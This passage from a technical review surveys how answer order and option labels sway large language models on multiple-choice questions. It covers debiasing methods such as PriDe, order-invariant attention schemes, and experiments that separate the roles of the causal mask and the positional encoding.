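In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also varied letters and order separately. They measured the sensitivity that remained after they had trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose the same text in every ordering. On six of seven benchmarks, the model's choices were less consistent when the order changed than when the letters did. The gap was widest on JudgeBench, where a model compares two answers. The model's verdict stayed the same in 79.0% of cases when the letters changed, but in only 45.5% when the order did. On a small version of MMLU, the difference was only about three points. The training varied letter and place together and may have reduced the two effects unequally, so these results are weak evidence about the model before training.

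Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, varied the type of label. Models saw the four answer options from questions in a Ukrainian exam for judges, but not the questions themselves, so that biases would show more clearly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first option whatever its label, choosing it 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. Its preference for the last option varied more with the label type. It chose that option 41.5% of the time with Latin letters, 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits. Ovcharov describes the bias as "positional first and token-dependent second".

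This is good evidence that the effect isn't just a bias against the token "A", but it doesn't completely separate the effect of place from that of the label. In all three versions, the first option has the first label of a familiar series, so a model that avoids whatever label begins a series would give the same result. Only tests with labels out of sequence, such as the reversals by Wei and colleagues, can rule that out.

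Ovcharov also moved the correct option through all four places, with the question still hidden. If a model ignored the text of the options, its accuracy at each place would equal how often it chose that place, so the four accuracies would add up to 100%. Sonnet's accuracy rose from 12% when the correct option was first to 65% when it was last, and its four accuracies added up to 143%. For GPT-5.6, which had almost no preference for any place, they added up to 201%. Both models could often recognise the right answer without seeing the question, but Sonnet's strong preference for certain places or letters distorted its result.

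When Nowak and colleagues replaced the option letters with identical dashes, accuracy on MMLU-Pro varied less across answer positions for 7 of 13 models. Identical labels rule out a letter preference, so the remaining variation must have another cause. Many of the models were most accurate when the options were in their original order, whether labeled with letters or dashes. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models rely on position, particularly those that also used position cues on NonsenseQA, a diagnostic test made of random words. However, a model that had seen the benchmark in training would also do best with the original order.

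### Estimating a prior and dividing it out

If a model has a steady bias toward certain letters, it should be possible to estimate that bias and correct for it. Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation) to do this. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is the product of a prior for the letter and a probability for the text beside it, rescaled so that the letter probabilities add up to 1.

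Suppose a list has only two options, Jupiter and Saturn. Based on content alone, the model assigns 60% to Saturn and 40% to Jupiter, and its prior is 75% for the letter A and 25% for B. With Jupiter at A, the products are 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 for A and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for B, so the model gives A 66.7%. With Saturn at A, it gives A 81.8%, so it answers A in both orders.

An evaluator sees only these output probabilities. To recover the prior, PriDe takes the geometric mean of each letter's probability over the K cyclic orderings:

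$$\text{prior}(d) \;\propto\; \Bigl(\prod_{s=1}^{K} P_s(d)\Bigr)^{1/K}.$$

Every text appears once beside every letter, so the texts contribute the same factor to each letter's mean and cancel out in the rescaling. Dividing each output by the prior then recovers the belief:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with Jupiter at A, Saturn at B | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Output with Saturn at A, Jupiter at B | 81.8% | 18.2% |
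| Geometric mean of the two | 0.739 | 0.246 |
| Prior, rescaled to add up to 100% | 75% | 25% |
| First output divided by the prior, rescaled | Jupiter 40% | Saturn 60% |
| Second output divided by the prior, rescaled | Saturn 60% | Jupiter 40% |

The corrected answer is Saturn in both orders. No step requires knowing the right answer.

To save computation, PriDe estimates priors on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and applies their average to the rest. With four options, this takes only 15% more computation than asking each question once. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it lowered the average spread by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3. It mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to one of the model's original top two.

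The averaging also limits PriDe. Suppose the model has the same 60/40 belief on another question but no letter preference. Dividing by the average prior of 75/25 makes it answer B in both orders, so the correction has made its choice of option depend on the order. If the letter preference on a third question is 90/10, the correction is too weak and the model still answers A in both orders.

Jiao, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, state as a theorem that dividing by a PriDe prior can't make an order-sensitive model's answers follow the texts. The theorem needs an exception, because the model in the two-planet example is order-sensitive and the division makes its answers follow the texts exactly. The division works there because the example satisfies PriDe's assumption perfectly, with a belief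 that doesn't depend on order and a prior that matches the question. How close trained models come to this has to be measured.

A successful correction wouldn't show that letters are the cause, because the estimated prior also includes any preference for places. Zheng and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the method can remove both preferences without telling them apart.

### How often answers change and where they land

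Ok and colleagues tested how much of the problem a correction like PriDe removes. They ran 41 open models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on up to 12 benchmarks, with the answer options in every cyclic ordering. One science question asks what type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini answers A in all four orderings, so it picks "heat", "electrical", "solar" and "light" in turn. When "electrical" is at A and "heat" is at B, "heat" still gets 44% of the probability, but "electrical" gets 56%.

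A common summary of bias counts how often a model picks each letter over all questions and orderings, then takes the standard deviation of these shares. Ok and colleagues show that this number is the product of two others. If a model chooses the same text in every ordering, that text appears once beside each letter, so the question adds equally to the counts for A, B, C and D. Only flipping questions can make the totals uneven. With *F* for the flip rate and *g(r)* for the share of the flipping questions' answers that land on letter *r*, the share over all answers is

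$$f(r) = (1-F)\,\frac{1}{K} + F\,g(r).$$

Subtracting the even share 1/K from both sides leaves *F* times the unevenness of *g*, and therefore

$$\text{SD}(f) = F \times \text{SD}(g).$$

They call the second factor the skew. It measures how unevenly the answers to flipping questions fall on the letters. Two invented models show how different behaviour can produce the same total:

| | First model | Second model |
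|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Flipping questions: shares of A, B, C, D | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |
| Skew | 0.087 | 0.173 |
| Flip rate × skew | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| All questions: shares of A, B, C, D | 0.31, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.31, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23 |

For the first model, the skew is the square root of (0.15² + 3 × 0.05²)/4, which is 0.087. The two models have the same overall letter counts, but the first changes its answer on twice as many questions. The identity follows from arithmetic alone and holds for any set of orderings in which each text appears in each place equally often. It describes how the total is made up but doesn't explain why a model changes its answers or has a skew.

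When Ok and colleagues divided out each model's estimated prior, the skew fell by 36% on average and the flip rate by only 2%. As a control, they assigned the same prior values to the wrong letters, and the skew rose by 34%. The estimated prior therefore captures where a model's changing answers tend to land. On benchmarks with at least three options, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping after the correction, but 2.7% started, as in the example with the mismatched prior, so the overall flip rate changed little.

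Wei and colleagues' method multiplies each text's probabilities from an ordering and its reversal, then picks the text with the highest product. With this method, 15.9% of questions stopped flipping and only 0.9% started. Both methods narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst answer letters by about the same amount, from 16.7 points to 9.6 with PriDe and 8.2 with the product. But this gap doesn't show that nearly all the answers that changed with the order still change under PriDe. The product sometimes settles on a wrong text. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every ordering by 6.2 points.

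The flip rate falls as accuracy rises, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across all pairs of model and benchmark, compared with −0.33 for the skew. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because every flipping question produces at least one wrong answer. A model that averages 95% over four orderings can therefore flip on at most 20% of questions. On benchmarks with two options, this limit alone could produce the correlation. On those with four, it does not constrain models at or below 75% accuracy, and among those models the correlation was still −0.88.

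The margin between the two most probable letters helps explain the rest. Ok and colleagues compared this margin, in the original order only, for flipping and stable questions. In a random pair of one flipping and one stable question, the flipping one had the smaller margin about 85% of the time. The margin also distinguished them, though less well, among questions that the model got wrong in every ordering, so it doesn't just reflect whether the model can answer correctly. Flips are therefore most common when the margin is small, but this doesn't show what makes a model favour one option.

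Some current closed models may have little order sensitivity left to explain. GPT-6.1-sol changed its answer on 3.6% of 535 MMLU questions across the four orderings. Its answers to two requests disagreed 1.6% of the time when the options were in different orders and 1.7% when they were in the same order. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often after reordering (21.0%) than after a simple repeat (16.8%). The researchers detected no skew in any of the three closed models tested.

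### What neither preference explains

PriDe leaves nearly all flips in the cyclic orderings. If each model had one fixed preference for each letter and one for each place, the same for all questions, the two would merge into a single prior in these orderings, and PriDe would remove it along with nearly all the flips. This is evidence against fixed preferences of either kind as the main reason why individual answers change, at least in the open models that Ok and colleagues tested. Correcting for the average preference for each place fails in a similar way in decision models.

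Ok and colleagues don't separate the possible reasons for the remaining flips, which include errors in estimating the prior and letter preferences that differ between questions. Estimation errors are probably not the main reason, since Zheng and colleagues got stable priors from samples of 2% to 20% of the questions. Letter preferences that differ between questions are still possible, but they can't explain why so many answers changed when Wei and colleagues reversed the order and left each text with its letter, or why Jev's answers changed when Song and colleagues moved options together with their identifiers. Those changes must come from how the model processes order, through the mask, the positional encoding or both.

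The origin of the label prior is also unclear. Zheng and colleagues doubt that it arises only because some letters are correct more often in the training data, since models of different sizes in the same family, trained on the same data, leaned towards different letters. They suspect an interaction between the data, model size and details of training. Newer models also differ. When Ovcharov hid the question and kept the letters in their usual order, Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of questions and Llama 3.3 70B on 8%, though these may be preferences about the first place rather than the letter.

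Fixed preferences also don't account for the effect options can have on one another, which the causal mask makes possible. Jeong and colleagues identified the wrong option most similar in meaning to the correct one and varied the distance between the two. Claude 3 Haiku chose this similar option in 43.6% of cases when the two were adjacent and 33.4% when they were apart. These must be shares of its wrong answers, since it answered about two thirds of the questions correctly. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

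That could be an effect of neighbouring options. But with only four places, keeping two options apart also puts at least one of them at an end of the list, so a preference for or against the ends could produce the same numbers. To rule this out, an experimenter could keep both options in the same places, with the same letters, and swap only the other two.

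## Experiments that remove order from the mask and the position numbers

If the order of the options affects a model's answer only through the causal mask and the positional encoding, then removing that order from both should prevent reordering from ever changing the answer, without changing any weights. Several research groups have tried this since 2024. The proof already guarantees that it works, so the experiments are more informative about how much accuracy the model loses and what happens when only the mask or only the positional encoding is changed.

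### Options that all start at the same position

McIlroy-Young and colleagues call their method Set-Based Prompting. It stops the tokens of one option from attending to those of another, and it starts every option at the same position number. For a prompt with a one-token question, two one-token options and a readout token, each row below gives the tokens that the token on the left may attend to:

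| Token | Position number | Question | Jupiter | Saturn | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| Jupiter | 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Saturn | 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Readout | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

An ordinary causal mask differs in one cell, which lets Saturn attend to Jupiter. The ordinary position numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Longer options keep their internal word order because their tokens are numbered upwards from the shared starting number, and each token can attend to the earlier tokens of its own option. The position numbers for the text after the list continue from the end of the longest option.

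The theorem states that reordering the options leaves every token's attention output unchanged. If $o_t(\pi)$ is the output for token *t* when the options stand in order π, then

$$o_t(\pi) = o_t(\pi') \quad \text{for every token } t \text{ and all orders } \pi, \pi'.$$

Tokens before the list can't attend to the options. A token inside an option attends only to the question and to its own option, at distances that no longer depend on the option's place in the list. A token after the list attends to every option, and each option keeps its position numbers when the order changes, so the attention sum has the same terms in every order. The same reasoning applies to the next layer.

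Wang and colleagues describe an older method with nearly the same arrangement, Parallel Context Windows (2023), which Ratner and colleagues developed to handle long texts. McIlroy-Young and colleagues applied the idea to the order of options. They tested it on models that had not been trained on such inputs, and they put each option in quotation marks instead of labeling it with a letter.

On MMLU, the method's accuracy with the Llama 2 models was within or above the middle half of the results that the same models got without it across all 24 orders of the options. With Llama 3, its accuracy was as low as that of the worst order.

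McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons for the loss. The model does less computation, each option's state contains less information because it can't draw on the other options, and the readout token attends to several tokens with the same position number, which never happens in training. They see a sign of the third problem in Llama 3, whose base and instruction-tuned versions scored almost the same on MMLU with the method. Without it, the tuned version scored significantly higher when a question was counted as correct if either of two option orders gave the right answer. The unfamiliar inputs may have cancelled the benefit of tuning.

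When the researchers put numbers back in front of the options, accuracy rose for every order, but the model's answer was no longer guaranteed to stay the same when the options were reordered. The theorem covers only the reordering of whole units, such as "A. Jupiter" and "B. Saturn". The usual test keeps the letters in place and swaps the texts, which creates new units, such as "A. Saturn" and "B. Jupiter", so the model can answer differently.

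### Changing one part at a time

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also changed only the mask or only the position numbers, and compared the original option order with its reverse on the first 20 MMLU subjects. Changing the mask reduced the variation between the two orders much more than changing the position numbers did, although the effect differed considerably between models. The order effect in those models therefore seems to depend more on the mask. But the new mask also stops all exchange of content between options, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of one-way attention.

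Egressy and Stühmer ran a similar comparison with training. They fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2B that differed in their mask and position numbers, then measured the drop from average to worst-case accuracy. The table gives this drop in percentage points for four benchmarks, including PIQA, on physical common sense, and SIQA, on social situations:

| Attention within the prompt | Position numbers | PIQA | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | SIQA |
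|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only (causal) | ordinary | 7.3 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| Backwards only (causal) | none | 10.8 | 20.9 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| Both directions | ordinary | 6.3 | 30.2 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Both directions | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both directions | shared start for options | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both directions, but not between options | shared start for options | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

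A model with order information in only the mask or only the position numbers keeps most of its order sensitivity. Removing the position numbers shrank the drop from average to worst-case accuracy on ARC-Challenge, but it also lowered average accuracy from 55.2% to 35.7%. Worst-case accuracy was 41% of the average for this version, compared with 43% for the ordinary model. So the mask and the positional encoding don't each contribute a fixed share of the sensitivity. When one loses its order information, fine-tuning can probably teach the model to rely on the other. McIlroy-Young and colleagues didn't retrain their models, which may be why changing the mask helped more in their test.

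The version with neither source of order is a bag-of-words model, and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 49%, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. Starting every option at the same position number restores the word order within each option, but if all tokens can attend to one another, nothing shows which words belong to the same option. For example, in the options "hot Venus" and "cold Mars", both adjectives have one position number and both planets have the next, so the model gives the same output as it would for "cold Venus" and "hot Mars". Blocking attention between the options solves this, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 51.3% to 57.8%.

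That last version is Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM. Across five base models and four benchmarks, Set-LLM had a higher average accuracy than the ordinary fine-tuned model in 18 of 20 comparisons, with some extra training for both. Removing the order of the options doesn't seem to reduce accuracy when the model is also trained with unordered options.

### Letting options see one another

Blocking attention between options might make it harder for a model to compare them. In Set-LLM, the question's tokens can attend to every option and the options can attend to the question, so information can still pass between options through the question from the second layer on. In Set-Based Prompting, the question comes first and can't attend to the options, so only the tokens after the list can combine information from different options.

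Wang and colleagues kept direct attention between options in their method, PINE (position-invariant inference). Each segment of the prompt, such as an option or a document, can attend to all the others, while the tokens inside a segment still attend only backwards. PINE also orders the segments separately for each segment. It places that segment last and sorts the others by how strongly the segment attends to them when RoPE is left out, with the strongest match nearest. If "Saturn" attends most to "Jupiter", less to "Uranus" and least to "Neptune", its ordering is Neptune, Uranus, Jupiter, Saturn, whatever the order in the prompt. The output is therefore the same for every prompt order, except in rare cases where very small attention weights tie.

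On RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two answers, PINE did better than methods that cut the answers off from each other:

| Model | Ordinary inference | Parallel Context Windows | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8% | 61.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 60.9% | 55.2% | 61.5% |

Judging two long answers may require more information to pass between the options than choosing a planet does. PINE took about twice as long as ordinary inference on the judging task and about eight times as long with 20 documents, though the researchers had not optimised their code. According to Liu and colleagues, RoToR (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) rotates the position numbers instead of assigning them by attention.

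### Do the mask and RoPE favour opposite ends?

To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues cut attention between segments but kept their ordinary RoPE positions. They gave Llama 3 8B a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The cut lowered accuracy most when the document with the answer was near the start. The model then generally favoured documents near the end, except at the last position tested. The researchers conclude that causal attention generally favours distant text, while RoPE generally favours nearby text.

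This is evidence about long documents, and the preference that remained after the cut may not come from RoPE itself, because trained weights determine how attention heads use it. The RewardBench results in the same paper support this doubt. The table gives accuracy when the better answer came first and when it came second:

| Model | Ordinary: better answer first | Ordinary: better answer second | Cut: better answer first | Cut: better answer second |
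|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.5% | 66.3% | 56.3% | 65.8% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 61.3% | 52.2% |

When the two answers could not attend to each other, only RoPE and the labels A and B distinguished their positions. Llama then favored the second answer and Qwen the first. If RoPE had a built-in preference for nearby text, it would push both models towards the second answer, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on training. The models may instead have opposite preferences for the letters A and B, but those would also come from training.

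Neither model showed much position bias in ordinary inference, and removing one of the two sources of order information increased it. Opposing effects may have nearly cancelled out before the removal, or the unfamiliar mask may have brought out a preference that otherwise rarely affected the answer.

The direction of the order bias also varies with model size in ordinary inference. Qwen1.5 4B scored 29.5% when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second, while Qwen1.5 110B scored 87.2% and 75.7%. Both models use a causal mask and RoPE.

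### Eight remedies on one model

Studies of single methods are hard to compare because they use different models and tests. Liu and colleagues, who audited ten decision models, also tried eight remedies on one model of their own. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to choose from a list, using about 891,000 questions. The model compares the final state of the readout token with the state at the end of each option, so the options need no letter labels. Over seven test sets, its accuracy averaged 67.9%, but it got only 57.5% of questions right in every order tested. A preference for certain letters can't explain this 10.4-point gap.

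| Remedy | Average accuracy | Drop to worst case, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 |
| Dividing out an average preference for each place (PriDe) | 67.9% | 12.5 |
| A separate temperature for each place | 68.0% | 10.4 |
| Two passes over the training data, with a new order each time | 68.6% | 9.8 |
| Averaging over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 |
| Averaging over all rotations | not run on the longest lists | not run on the longest lists |
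| Making a shortlist, then averaging over its rotations | 68.5% | 0 |
| Encoding each option without the question | 60.5% | 0 |
| Tree attention, without retraining | 66.8% | 0 |
| Tree attention, in training as well | 67.9% | 0 |

Tree attention uses the layout of Set-Based Prompting, in which options are parallel branches from the same question. Applying it to the already trained baseline lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points, with a larger loss on long lists (2.3 points with 151 options) than on ARC-Challenge, which has four options (0.4 points). The model matched the baseline's average accuracy when it was trained with tree attention from the start. Tree attention takes one pass per question instead of the eight needed to average over eight orders. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic still changed the answer for at most 0.06% of pairs of orders, but no answers changed in 32-bit arithmetic.

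Accuracy on these tasks also doesn't seem to depend on attention between options, but it does depend on attention from the options to the question. Encoding the options without the question lowered accuracy most on negated questions, such as which item does not belong to a group. Accuracy on these questions was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the baseline and 68.1% for tree attention.

### Why a correction for each place fails

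PriDe and the temperatures apply the same correction to a given place in the list on every question, so they can't remove a preference that changes from one question to the next. Liu and colleagues infer that most of the baseline's sensitivity comes from preferences that change in this way.

The temperatures' failure is good evidence for this, because the researchers fitted them with the correct answers to other questions from the same test set, and the drop was still 10.4 points. PriDe's worse result is less informative because, on the sets with 60 to 151 options, it had to estimate a preference for every place from 10 to 15 questions. On MMLU, which has far more questions and only four places, PriDe left the drop almost unchanged, at 9.3 points instead of 9.1.

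However, the researchers had shuffled their training data so that the correct answer was equally likely to be in any position. A model trained on data that favored some positions could have a strong overall preference for them, and correcting for each position would then help more.

The results from averaging over rotations suggest what the question-specific effects depend on. A full set of rotations puts each option in every place once. If an option's score depended only on its text and its own place, however the two interact, it would have the same set of scores over the rotations whatever the starting order. A geometric mean over the rotations would then always rank the options the same way.

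On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, this kind of averaging still left a drop of 8.8 points, about half the original 17.1. The method also divides out an estimated preference for each place, which may add noise, but a plain average over the rotations left nearly the same drop. Averaging over eight random orders left a smaller drop of 7.8 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that rotations may preserve some bias because they keep the relative order of the options. For example, Saturn comes directly after Jupiter in all but one rotation of the planet list.

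Much of the sensitivity therefore seems to depend on the options' positions relative to one another. Both the causal mask and the position numbers can produce this dependence, and the averaging results don't show how much each contributes.

### What removing order can prove

Tree attention completely removes order sensitivity, even from models that are otherwise very sensitive to order. The proof predicts this result if the mask and the position numbers carry all the information about the order of the options. Liu and colleagues note that linear or hybrid attention needs its own implementation, since changing a standard mask isn't enough.

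Tree attention would completely remove a preference for a place even if the mask and the position numbers hadn't created it. A model that learned from exams to favour the third place, for example, still needs the mask or the position numbers to find that place. The theorem holds for every possible set of weights, so a drop of zero doesn't show how the original weights came to favour a place.

Better evidence on this question comes from models that lack either the causal mask or positional encodings, and from training that changes the weights without altering either one.

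### Order sensitivity without a causal mask

*Maya a1* reports results for Laya, a decision model whose tokens can attend in both directions. Laya's encoder, ModernBERT, uses rotary positions, but the two layers that then compare the options contain no position information. The order of the options can therefore affect the answer only through the encoder's rotary positions. Laya still changed its answer on 25.8% of 951 questions when the researchers reordered the options.

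Laya was also more accurate when the correct option came first (77.1%) than when it came last (67.0%). A first-place advantage therefore doesn't require a causal mask. Laya may have learned this advantage, because its training scripts by default present the options in the order each question lists them.

The researchers then fine-tuned Laya in three ways on the same 2,818 examples. The parallel layout in the table starts the options at the same position and blocks attention between them, like tree attention. For the last column, the researchers gave the model 12 options with identical descriptions, randomly assigned the option names to places, and compared the probabilities of the most and least favoured places.

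| Version of Laya | Answers changed by reordering | Average accuracy | Most favoured place relative to least favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 25.8% | 69.1% | 4.9 times |
| Fine-tuned, options in fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% | 1.4 times |
| Fine-tuned, options shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% | 2.2 times |
| Fine-tuned, parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% | 1.2 times |

Fine-tuning in a fixed order more than halved the flip rate, although the encoder still had the same position information. This version was much more accurate, so it probably had larger margins, which a small preference for one position can't overcome. Shuffling lowered the flip rate further, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because the rate varied across random seeds, from 7.2% to 9.6% with shuffling and from 8.6% to 13.8% without it.

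With identical options, the shuffled version preferred certain positions more strongly than the unshuffled one. On ordinary questions, reordering the options changes its answer less often because the content usually decides the answer, but a preference remains when the content doesn't favour any option. The parallel layout nearly eliminated the preference for certain positions but not the preference for certain option names. Names, like letters, are part of the prompt's content, so removing order can't neutralise them.

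Khan, Tiwari and Navin Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, tested Laya with 24 random orders of 12 options. The released version changed its answer on 31% of questions, a version trained with shuffled options did so on 11%, and one with the parallel layout never did. Accuracy was also higher for early places on two of the researchers' question sets, falling by 6 to 8 points from the first place to the last. They added that analysis after seeing the data, and the test they had planned beforehand found a clear effect of place in only one of six cases.

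Other encoders are also sensitive to order. According to Khan and colleagues, Stekel found in 2026 that compact encoders that read all the options together changed 12–23% of their answers after a reordering. When Egressy and Stühmer let Gemma 2B's tokens attend in both directions, reordering the options still lowered its accuracy by nearly as much as before.

### Training with the mask unchanged

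If the weights determine how strongly order affects the answer, training should be able to change the effect without changing the mask or the position numbers. Liu and colleagues tested this by training their model for four passes over the same data. The drop from average to worst-case accuracy was 10.4 points after one pass, and after four passes it was 14.2 points if the options kept the same order and 9.5 points if each pass used a new order. Both four-pass models had the same architecture and saw the same questions equally often.

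The comparison with the baseline therefore understates the effect of shuffling. Repeating the data seems to make a model more sensitive to order, probably through overfitting, and shuffling more than offset this increase. On a set with 60 options, however, shuffling offset only part of it. The drop was 11.0 points for the baseline, 15.1 after four shuffled passes and 19.5 after four passes in a fixed order.

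Some methods train a model directly to give consistent answers across orders. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a permutation-aware version of GRPO, but reordering still changed many of the model's JudgeBench verdicts. According to Liu and colleagues, PEARL (Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on the orders that are worst for it. Other researchers add a term to the training loss that penalises differences between a model's answers in different orders.

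These methods can make a model less sensitive to order, but they can't guarantee the same answer for every order. A list of ten options has 3,628,800 possible orders, and training covers only a few of them for each question.

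## What happens inside trained models when the order changes

Interpretability researchers study a trained model by replacing one of its internal states during a run and checking whether the answer changes. In principle, this technique could trace an order effect from an option's state to the letter the model prints. Most of their work on multiple-choice questions covers only part of that path, and the most direct test of the causal mask moves a reading passage rather than the options.

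### A passage before or after the options

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave reading-comprehension questions with four options to 21 decoder-only models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. One prompt put the passage first, followed by the question and the options. The other put the passage after the options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which was about the same as with no passage.

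Ok and Lee tested three explanations. The first is that passage-first prompts are more common in training data, so the other format is unfamiliar. If so, instruction tuning should widen the gap, because it uses many passage-first prompts. But in nine matched pairs of models, the gap averaged 14.7 points before tuning and 14.1 after. Five solved examples in the passage-last format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Ok and Lee conclude that training data is not the main cause. Their comparison doesn't rule out an influence from pretraining, though, because the untuned models may also have been trained mostly on texts in which a passage precedes the questions about it.

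Ok and Lee ruled out a second explanation, that a long passage makes the model lose track of the options. When they asked the models to repeat the options, the models got 94.7% right with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

The third explanation is the causal mask. If the passage comes last, the states of the options can't contain anything from it. Models whose tokens attend in both directions don't have this limit, so the gap should disappear in them:

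| Type of model | Passage first | Passage last | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only (21 models) | 69.3% | 54.5% | 14.72 |
| Encoder-decoder (Flan-T5, four sizes) | 68.0% | 65.7% | 2.30 |
| Encoder-only (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT) | 21.7% | 21.7% | 0.02 |
| FalconMamba 7B Instruct | 74.0% | 55.2% | 18.7 |
| Dream 7B Instruct | 79.6% | 78.1% | 1.5 |

The gap of 0.02 points is not evidence that the causal mask causes order sensitivity, because guessing gives 25% on these questions and a model that scores 22% has no above-chance accuracy to lose when the passage moves. Flan-T5 and Dream are much better tests because they answer most questions correctly in both orders. Flan-T5 processes the whole prompt with a bidirectional encoder, and Dream is a diffusion model whose tokens can attend in both directions within a block. FalconMamba has no attention and therefore no causal mask, but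 it processes text strictly from left to right. Its large gap suggests that the cause is left-to-right processing in general, of which the causal mask is one form.

### Changing what the options' states contain

Ok and Lee then intervened in the decoder-only models in three ways. In the passage-first prompt, they blocked only the attention from the options to the passage, and average accuracy fell by 26.8 points. In the passage-last prompt, they used activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. They ran the same question in both formats and replaced the options' states in the middle and later layers with those from the passage-first run. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage, where they can attend to it, raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

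The averages hide large differences between families. The table gives the mean change in accuracy for each family, calculated from the results for individual models:

| Family | Gap between formats | Attention to passage blocked | Options' states copied in | Options repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (6 models) | 13.1 | −12.6 | −1.0 | +7.7 |
| Qwen (11 models) | 15.7 | −40.1 | +9.2 | +7.4 |
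| Gemma (4 models) | 14.4 | −11.5 | +7.5 | +11.2 |

In Llama and Gemma, blocking the attention lowered accuracy about as much as moving the passage did, as the mask explanation predicts. In Qwen, blocking it lowered accuracy far more, and most of the Qwen models did no better than guessing on several tests. The edit probably also damaged something else in them. The main text of the paper reports nearly equal drops for the three families, which doesn't match its results for each model. Copying the states helped most Qwen and Gemma models but not Llama, so a state that has drawn on the passage isn't always enough to restore the answer. Repeating the options helped all 21 models.

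Reasoning in writing, which adds tokens after both the passage and the options, reduced the gap from 14.7 to 7.5 points in the 21 models and from 11.8 to 2.0 points in the larger Gemini 3 Flash.

According to Ok and Lee, a prompt that puts the passage last leaves the whole comparison between evidence and options to the final step, but the causal mask doesn't require this. Words in the passage can attend to the question and options before them, so the representation of "Saturn" in a passage about moons could encode which option the word supports. The readout token could then attend to that word. With this order, the mask prevents information from flowing from the passage to the options but allows it to flow from the options to the passage, and the 21 models seem to make poor use of this.

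Models can make better use of a late passage when the task suits it. Ok and Lee gave ten of the models open questions whose answers they had to find in a passage. The F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 61.2 with the passage first, 49.5 with it last and 17.3 without it, so a late passage still helped considerably. How much a model loses when causal attention blocks one path for information depends on how it has learned to use the remaining paths.

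### What this means for the order of the options

Ok and Lee moved part of the prompt but kept the options in the same order. Their interventions are still good evidence that the causal mask determines what an option's state contains, and that this content can change the answer. Reordering the options changes those states through the same mask.

The effect isn't the same size when only the options are reordered. An option that can't attend to the passage loses the evidence for the answer, but moving Jupiter from the bottom of a list to the top only stops its state from attending to three rival planets. Liu and colleagues blocked attention between options altogether, and their model lost no average accuracy when they also trained it that way.

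The gap between the two formats shrank as the correct answer moved down the list, from 22.4 points for A to 20.5 for B, 19.2 for C and 9.9 for D. Ok and Lee suggest that later options benefit from being closer to the passage. But when the passage comes last, the causal mask prevents all four options from attending to it, so the mask alone can't explain why the gap was smallest for D. The positional encoding could contribute, because D is nearest to the passage, and so could a preference for answering D when a model can't use the evidence.

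### Why a causal model can't sort a list in place

One way to make answers independent of order would be to sort the options first. Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, prove that a simplified causal transformer can't do this, however many layers it has. The model receives a description of how someone shuffled a list, written as a matrix *P*, and then the shuffled list $Y_P$. It has to recover the original,

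$$Y = P^{\top} Y_P.$$

Suppose the list Jupiter, Saturn is shuffled to Saturn, Jupiter. To restore the original order in place, the state at the first position would need information about Jupiter, but the causal mask blocks attention to later positions in every layer. Undoing any shuffle that changes the order requires moving at least one item to an earlier position.

Without the mask, two layers are enough to apply the shuffle. The first layer copies the description of the shuffle next to the items, and the second uses that description as attention weights to carry out the multiplication above. Alur and colleagues trained small two-layer models on lists of ten items. The model without a mask had an error of about 0.00015, while the model with one had an error of 2.5, no better than guessing.

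The proof covers what a model with attention but no feedforward layers could compute with any weights, regardless of training. The result also depends on where the model has to write its output. Alur and colleagues prove that a causal model can restore the order in two layers if blank tokens follow the list, because it can then write the sorted list in those positions. They conjecture that extra "thinking" tokens may help language models in the same way, even if the tokens are meaningless.

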